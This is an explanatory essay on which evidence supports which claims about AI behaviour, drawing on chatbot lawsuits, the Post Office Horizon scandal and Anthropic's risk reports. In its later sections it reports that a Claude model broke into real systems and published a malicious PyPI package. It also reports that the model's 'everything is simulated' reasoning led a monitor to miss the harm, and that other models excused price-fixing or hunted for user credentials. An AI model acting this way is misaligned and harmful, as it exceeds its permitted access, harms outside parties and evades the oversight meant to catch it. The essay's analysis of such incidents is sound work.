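Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and their complaint relied on conversations with ChatGPT that they had found on his phone. Their case depends on what ChatGPT told him and whether it contributed to his death. The original logs are far better evidence on both questions than anything ChatGPT might write today.

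In its response that November, OpenAI argued that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively. It submitted fuller transcripts to the court under seal, and said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI was disputing the context of the quotes more than their authenticity. In US federal courts, Rule 106 lets a party insist that the jury also hear any other parts of a statement that fairness requires. The replies directing Raine to seek help may affect how a jury sees the whole exchange, but they don't show that ChatGPT never gave a harmful reply.

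Other claims in the same suit, such as that the product's design was defective or that the company should have known about a danger, need other evidence. For these, a family can use conversations with other users, internal tests and new runs of the model. The company may also want to show that such replies are rare. Rarity could be relevant to whether the company took reasonable care, but it is much less relevant to whether one person read a particular sentence.

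A family may not have the logs. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025, alleges in its lawsuit that ChatGPT fed his delusions. He posted videos of some conversations online, but according to the complaint, OpenAI declined to give the estate the full history. Re-running ChatGPT could show that it sometimes encourages delusions, but not what it told him in the conversations he didn't post.

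#### Outputs that lawyers asked for

In copyright cases, the plaintiffs often generate the outputs themselves by prompting the model. Defendants argue that ordinary users would never have typed those prompts, and they can accept that the model wrote the outputs while doing so. The strength of that argument depends on what the plaintiff has to prove.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided in November 2025, the Munich Regional Court accepted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, and that the users who write the prompts are responsible for the outputs. The court found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.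 It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the prompts were so simple. The judgment was open to appeal.

Part of GEMA's claim was that the model's weights contained its members' lyrics. One long, nearly exact match is strong evidence of this if the prompt didn't supply the words and the model couldn't look them up. How often users ask for lyrics makes little difference to this question, though a low rate would matter more to the amount of damage.

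Actual use mattered much more in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, an English High Court case also decided in November 2025. During the trial, Getty, a picture agency, dropped its copyright claim over the outputs of the image generator Stable Diffusion after Stability blocked the prompts at issue. It continued with a trade mark claim over generated images with imitations of its watermarks. Stability argued that Getty's prompts were contrived because some copied captions from Getty's website.

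Getty's team elicited outputs showing that versions of the model could produce a watermark. For this claim, the judge, Joanna Smith, also needed evidence of how people used the model, to decide whether real users in the UK would have received such images. She found some infringement by early versions of the model but not by later ones, and described her findings as "extremely limited in scope".

*The New York Times v. OpenAI* involves both kinds of question. OpenAI complained that the newspaper had made tens of thousands of attempts, and that its prompts included passages from the articles it wanted ChatGPT to reproduce. Even if the resulting examples are unrepresentative, they can be evidence that the model memorised an article if the reproduced text goes well beyond the text in the prompt. OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT harms the market for the newspaper's journalism,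 which is why the dispute over preserving and producing users' logs became so important.

A defendant may be unable to find out how many attempts the plaintiff made, even when the number matters. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by book authors in California, OpenAI asked for all the prompts the plaintiffs' lawyers had tried before filing suit, including the unsuccessful ones. A magistrate judge agreed, but in August 2024 the district judge overruled that decision, holding that the prompts were protected because they reflected the lawyers' thinking. The plaintiffs had to disclose only the prompts and outputs behind the examples in their complaint.

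The ruling protects a lawyer's freedom to investigate, but it also means the court sees the successful attempts without learning how many failed. To estimate the success rate, each side can hire an expert to run a test planned in advance and report every result. OpenAI can also measure the rate in its own logs, which an outside plaintiff can use only with a court's help.

### England's presumption that computers work

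Under US rules, the party that offers a computer's output bears most of the burden of showing that it is dependable. Courts in England and Wales instead presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could admit its output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, after the Law Commission concluded that it was burdensome and did little good.

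The presumption contributed to the Post Office scandal. Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls in the accounts of local post offices. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran those branches, in cases that relied on Horizon data. Many had repeatedly told the Post Office that the figures were wrong. Seema Misra was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021.

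A printout from Horizon could be an authentic record of what the system displayed even if the shortfall it showed never existed. The record was also less secure than the Post Office had claimed. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

A defendant could in principle rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records, and the Post Office failed to disclose important ones. Some faults appeared only when a branch lost its connection or someone pressed keys in an unusual order, so re-running transactions under normal conditions could easily have missed them. In 2024, Parliament took the exceptional step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by law.

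Draft Rule 901(c) poses a milder version of the same risk, because a person who challenges an item has to produce evidence of fabrication before the other side has to prove anything. This is reasonable when both sides can examine the original file, but much harder on the challenger when the only useful records are on the other side's servers.

The presumption that a computer was working correctly is an especially poor fit for language models. Horizon was malfunctioning when it reported false shortfalls, but a chatbot can report one while its hardware and software are working exactly as designed, because it generates probable text and some probable text is false. Evidence that the computer was working correctly therefore wouldn't show that the chatbot's output was true.

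Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases, and the presumption was still in place when the consultation closed. The ministry suggested focusing on evidence that software generates and excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The change would then cover a Horizon balance but not a message between two people. A chatbot's log is harder to classify, because a device recorded the conversation and software generated one side of it. A court would still have to ask whether a party was using the log to prove what the chatbot told someone or that the chatbot was right.

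## Which safety claims need which kind of evidence?

Courts that relied on Horizon's printouts treated good evidence for one claim as proof of another, and people make the same mistake about AI. Most safety claims fall into seven categories.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happened | A trustworthy record of the event, including the full input | Signs of forgery, or a complete independent log without the event | Treating clean re-runs as a refutation |
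| This model or company was responsible | A record of who supplied the model, instructions and tools, plus re-runs with one of them changed | A record that the output came from elsewhere, or re-runs in which removing the supposed cause makes no difference | Assuming that only one party can be at fault |
| The model can do it | One attested success that luck or hidden help can't explain | Evidence of luck, help or leaked answers | Treating failed attempts as proof that it can't |
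| It tends to do it | Many runs under stated conditions, all reported | A much lower rate in enough runs under the same conditions | Generalising from transcripts that people chose to share |
| It does not or cannot do it | Many clean runs of a test that can detect the behaviour, or a barrier that someone has checked | One attested case | Reading "none found" as "never" |
| The problem has been fixed | The failure reproduced in the old version, then the same test on the new one | A similar failure rate in the new version | Testing only the new version |
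| The promised test or safeguard was run | Records made at the time | A gap in those records | Showing that the safeguard works today |

### Establishing what happened and who was responsible

Suppose the company in the heart-medicine dispute keeps logs of 99% of its conversations and can't find the user's. Logs would be missing for 1% of genuine conversations and for all invented ones, so the failed search multiplies the odds of forgery by 100. Twenty re-runs that don't produce the bad advice multiply those odds by only about 1.2, even if the chatbot gives that advice 1% of the time when the transcript is genuine and never when it's invented. The search is therefore much better evidence than the re-runs, as long as the company can support its 99% figure.

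Responsibility is harder to establish because a model's output depends on several parties. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take 80 mg of a drug with a safe limit of 40 mg, and an investigator finds in the log that the hospital's instructions gave the limit as 80 mg. The investigator can correct the instructions and sample the answer again. If the bad advice falls from 90% of answers to 1%, the hospital's mistake caused most of the problem. Whether the developer should have built a model that questions unsafe limits is a separate question, which depends on the developer's promises and the law.

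Several parties can also be responsible at once. Anthropic reports that one outside partner built all the exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems in 2026. It believes the break-ins wouldn't have happened if those exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it also blames the models' recklessness. Both can be true, because either isolating the exercises or training more careful models might have prevented the harm.

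### One success and any number of failures

One well-attested success can establish that a model is able to do something, provided luck is an implausible explanation. One right answer to a four-option question doesn't meet that condition, but ten in a row would, because guessing would produce them only about once in a million attempts.

Claude Mythos 5's break-in was too complicated to be luck, so one transcript of it is enough to establish the capability. The model needed an email address to register with PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. According to Anthropic, it tried to pay for the phone number that an email account required. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published three versions of a malicious package. Even so, Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

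Failed attempts are weaker evidence, because a better prompt or harness might bring out an ability that the tests missed. Even a low success rate can be dangerous if the user can tell which attempts worked. If each attempt at an attack costs $1 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a success costs about $1,000 on average. By contrast, an autopilot that lands safely once in 1,000 attempts is useless, because nobody can discard the failed landings.

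A claim about a tendency needs evidence from many runs and must specify which uses it covers. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers about heart medicine, and one conversation in 10,000 is about heart medicine, the rate across all conversations is one in a million. The 1% figure matters more to a heart patient, but the company could use the overall rate to estimate how many complaints to expect.

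Test runs without a failure can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, so a company that claims a model *cannot* do something has to identify what prevents it. A model with no network connection can't email anyone, however badly it behaves, and this gives stronger assurance than a million clean runs would.

Somebody still has to check that the test machine has no internet connection. The prompts in the 2026 exercises wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Engineers could have tested this by trying to reach an outside address from the machine.

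Other "cannot" claims rest on a missing skill. If a model fails the easier steps of an attack even with the best harness available, it probably can't complete the whole attack. That argument no longer applies once the model passes tests of those steps, even if it still can't complete the attack.

### Has the problem been fixed?

Suppose a company changes its chatbot, asks the heart-medicine question 300 times without getting a bad answer, and announces a fix. If the old version gave bad answers in 30 of 300 runs of the same test, the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. If the old version also had 300 clean runs, the new runs aren't evidence that the change did anything, though they still put an upper bound of about 1% on the new version's rate of bad answers.

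Anthropic therefore had to reproduce the bad behaviour in Mythos 5 before its tests of newer models could be informative. In the rebuilt hacking exercise, the rate of severe harm fell from about 80% to about 30%, a large improvement that did not eliminate the problem.

A stored transcript of a past failure is sometimes enough to test a safeguard, so nobody has to get the model to misbehave again. Anthropic used this kind of test to check whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied most closely. The filter in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions when the model works without supervision, would have blocked two of the three. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

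The replay becomes less informative after the safeguard blocks an action. A live model might then stop or try another route, and the old transcript can't show which.

If a failure is too rare to reproduce, a company may still be able to show that it removed a known cause. For example, it can close a misconfigured internet connection and then try to connect. A failed attempt shows that the route is closed, but not that the model would behave better if another one opened.

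### Was the safeguard switched on?

Suppose a company has promised to pass every reply from its hospital chatbot through a filter. In June, the company shows an auditor that the filter catches 99% of dangerous replies. The demonstration is good evidence about the filter in June, but the filter could still have been off for all of February.

An auditor can check whether the filter ran on every reply in February by comparing the billing system's count of replies with the filter's log. If the billing system counted 10 million replies and the log has 9.4 million verdicts, either 600,000 replies went out unfiltered or the log is incomplete. Ideally, the two records come from different systems, so that one fault is less likely to affect both.

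The company could make future gaps easier to find by sending the live filter a known dangerous reply every hour and logging the verdict. It would then learn within about an hour if the filter stopped working, but no one can run this test retroactively for last February.

### Results that anyone can check

Some outputs can be checked without any record of where they came from. If someone says an AI factored 8,051 into 83 and 97, multiplying the two numbers confirms the answer.

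A machine-checked proof works in much the same way. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts every step, the proof is correct whether a mathematician or a model wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about.

The claim that an AI found the proof *unaided* needs a record of the process, including the prompts, any hints, the papers the model read and the failed attempts. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, mentions such a dispute. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved a million-dollar mathematics problem, and a mathematician alleged that the models had used some of his work without credit. His allegation could be true even if the proof is correct.

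#### The dispute over Claude's enzyme

A biological finding announced that month led to a more complicated dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a system, called ART, found "with only high-level direction from our scientists". ART occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats that resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

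*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's team gave agents running Mythos 5 a single brief to find new systems built around this type of enzyme in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input and filed 19 reports. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

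According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published its findings but had shared unpublished information with Claude, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had used it to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts.

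Mestre later told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he couldn't demonstrate that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

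The dispute involves several claims that need different evidence:

- **The pattern exists.** Anyone with the DNA sequences can check this, and neither side disputes it. What the system does is still unknown, and Constantin notes that Anthropic hasn't shown that the enzyme is active.
- **Claude found it without help.** This needs the complete log of the search and a history of the brief, including any earlier versions or failed searches. The public accounts don't quite agree. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's post as limiting the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work". But the technical report describes a later phase in which the authors directed the analysis, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".
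- **Claude hadn't learned it from Mestre.** A log of the search can't settle this, because any influence would be in the weights. An independent auditor could search the training data for passages from the Copenhagen team's drafts.
- **Mestre's team saw it first.** This needs dated records. Recul reports that Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. If he released those conversations, their dates could support his claim, although Anthropic might have to confirm them.

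If Mythos 5 ran the search again from the same brief and found ART with nobody intervening, that would be good evidence that it didn't need human direction during the search. But a second run wouldn't show whether it had originally learned the pattern from Mestre, because it could find the pattern again either way.

A better test of Mestre's original worry would use a model trained before his team first described the repeats to Claude. The agents would also need to have no access to recent papers, since ART is now in the literature. If the older model found ART, training on the team's work would no longer be needed to explain the result. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the older model might be less capable. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that the team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years, so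 a suitable model might be quite old.

Both sides could be right about priority, because Anthropic's statement concerns published work and Mestre's claim concerns work he hadn't published. Anthropic's account of the search phase is detailed and nobody has contradicted it with evidence, but it comes from the company making the claim. There is no public evidence that Mestre's conversations reached the training data.

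Even complete records wouldn't settle whether Claude made a discovery, because people disagree about what a discovery is. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman reject the view that a discoverer must have capacities such as meta-reflective awareness, which AI systems are said to lack. The biologist Lucas Harrington argued, in a post that Newsroom America describes, that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

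### Sorting the claims in a risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates several kinds of catastrophic risk. It rates none above "low", but the ratings depend on different kinds of claim. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the main changes since the previous report.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating is mostly a claim that the models do not do certain things, so it needs an upper bound on how often rare behaviour occurs and evidence that the tests could detect it. Anthropic published the rating in mid-August, before it withdrew its July explanation of the break-ins. A rating that depends on why a model did something can need revision when the explanation is withdrawn, even if there has been no new incident.

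Companies often support such ratings by combining several layers of protection. Suppose a model does something harmful in one run in 1,000 and a monitor misses one harmful run in 100. If the two failures are independent, undetected harm occurs in one run in 100,000. But the failures can be linked. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 insisted that everything was simulated while it took harmful actions, and this reasoning also led a monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. If such reasoning causes the monitor to miss every harmful run, the rate of undetected harm is one in 1,000.

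The rating for automated research stayed at "low", though ai.rud.is thought Anthropic was noticeably less confident in it. One reason for the lower confidence is that the company's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning the models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. Low scores could have supported a claim that the models cannot do the work, but high scores show only that they can do the test tasks, not how much more they can do.

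The same part of the risk report included the claim that AI had not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. That claim is about a particular period, so it needs records of the company's progress. Running the models again can show what they contribute to a task, but not how fast the company was working in June.

The rating for known chemical and biological weapons depends partly on whether safeguards were running. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively worsened this rating after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Testing the classifiers afterwards could not have shown whether they had worked throughout those months. The company would need stored conversations from the period to find out whether anyone exploited the gap.

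According to METR, an earlier Anthropic report, from 2025, rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible" and applied this assessment to future models within a specified scope. No record or re-run of Opus 4 can directly test a later model. Whether the assessment holds for a new model depends on how closely that model resembles the old one, so each new model needs at least enough testing to show that it falls within the scope.

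An outside review may cover less than a company's conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that the evidence was generally clearly represented, though more analysis would have helped in places. This finding concerns how well the report presents its evidence. A clearly presented set of tests that found no sabotage can still be too small to support a claim that sabotage is very unlikely.

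### "We couldn't reproduce it"

Critics could object that a demand for reproduction gives companies an easy way to dismiss real harms. The company controls the model, the hidden instructions and the logs, and it can replace the model before anyone investigates. The victim may then have no way to run the old version. If 20 re-runs don't reproduce the problem, the company can call the original answer a fluke.

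A good record establishes that a harmful event occurred, even if no one can reproduce it. A company that calls the event "isolated" should support that claim by searching its logs or by running enough tests to put a useful upper bound on how often such events happen. If it has deleted the model, it can't use the lack of a reproduction as evidence.

More severe harms require a lower bound. In a product with ten million uses a day, 300 clean runs are compatible with a 1% rate, or 100,000 cases a day. That many rude replies might be tolerable, but even ten lethal ones would not be. A company therefore needs far more evidence to dismiss a severe harm as a fluke than to dismiss a trivial one.

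This answers the logical objection better than the practical one. Users can't search a company's logs or make it run thousands of tests, so a company can keep repeating that it found nothing. When the harm is severe and only the company has the evidence, a regulator or court needs the power to demand it and to draw conclusions from a refusal.

### "Somebody provoked it"

The opposite worry is that one alarming transcript will determine policy for everyone. A popular chatbot has so many conversations that even extremely rare failures will occur, and some users work hard to provoke them. A hasty response can do more harm than the original problem. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day about medicines and gives dangerous advice in one answer. A new filter blocks that answer but also wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others, so about 1,000 people a day lose an answer they may have needed.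 Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the bad advice was and what those people do instead.

A single event can still put bounds on a rate if the number of uses is known. One case in ten million uses gives a 95% range from about one in 400 million to one in 1.8 million, assuming that every case would have come to light. If only one case in 100 comes to light, the range is from about one in four million to one in 18,000. These ranges are wide, but the upper end may justify action if each case could kill someone.

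A provoked output is still important if the people who could cause or suffer the harm would plausibly create the same conditions. A model that gives weapon instructions only after 500 attempts to get round its safeguards has a serious problem, because a determined attacker might make 500 attempts. It matters less if a chatbot insults a user who spent an hour asking to be insulted, because hardly anyone else is at risk.

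The response can also be proportionate to the evidence. One severe, well-attested event justifies saving the records, searching for similar cases, adding a test and temporarily restricting a dangerous feature. Permanent rules that heavily burden other users should usually wait for evidence of how often the problem occurs, unless the possible harm is so great that waiting would be reckless.

For example, Anthropic responded to the seven runs involved in the 2026 break-ins by strengthening its monitoring, hardening its test environments, setting requirements for outside partners and adding tests for the behaviour, although it didn't know how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Most of these changes had little downside for ordinary users.

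Anthropic had already seen milder versions of the same behaviour. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running programs for users' credentials. Anthropic writes that the break-ins changed its view of how severe the consequences of such failures could be. A single attested event can therefore be important because of its severity, even when it adds little evidence about how often such events happen.

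Claims about severity also need evidence, because a worried reader can see the start of a catastrophe in almost any odd output. Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database, but a chatbot that writes in a role-play that it plans to destroy humanity has so far only produced text. Before that text is used to justify a burdensome restriction, someone should test whether the model acts on such plans when it has the tools.
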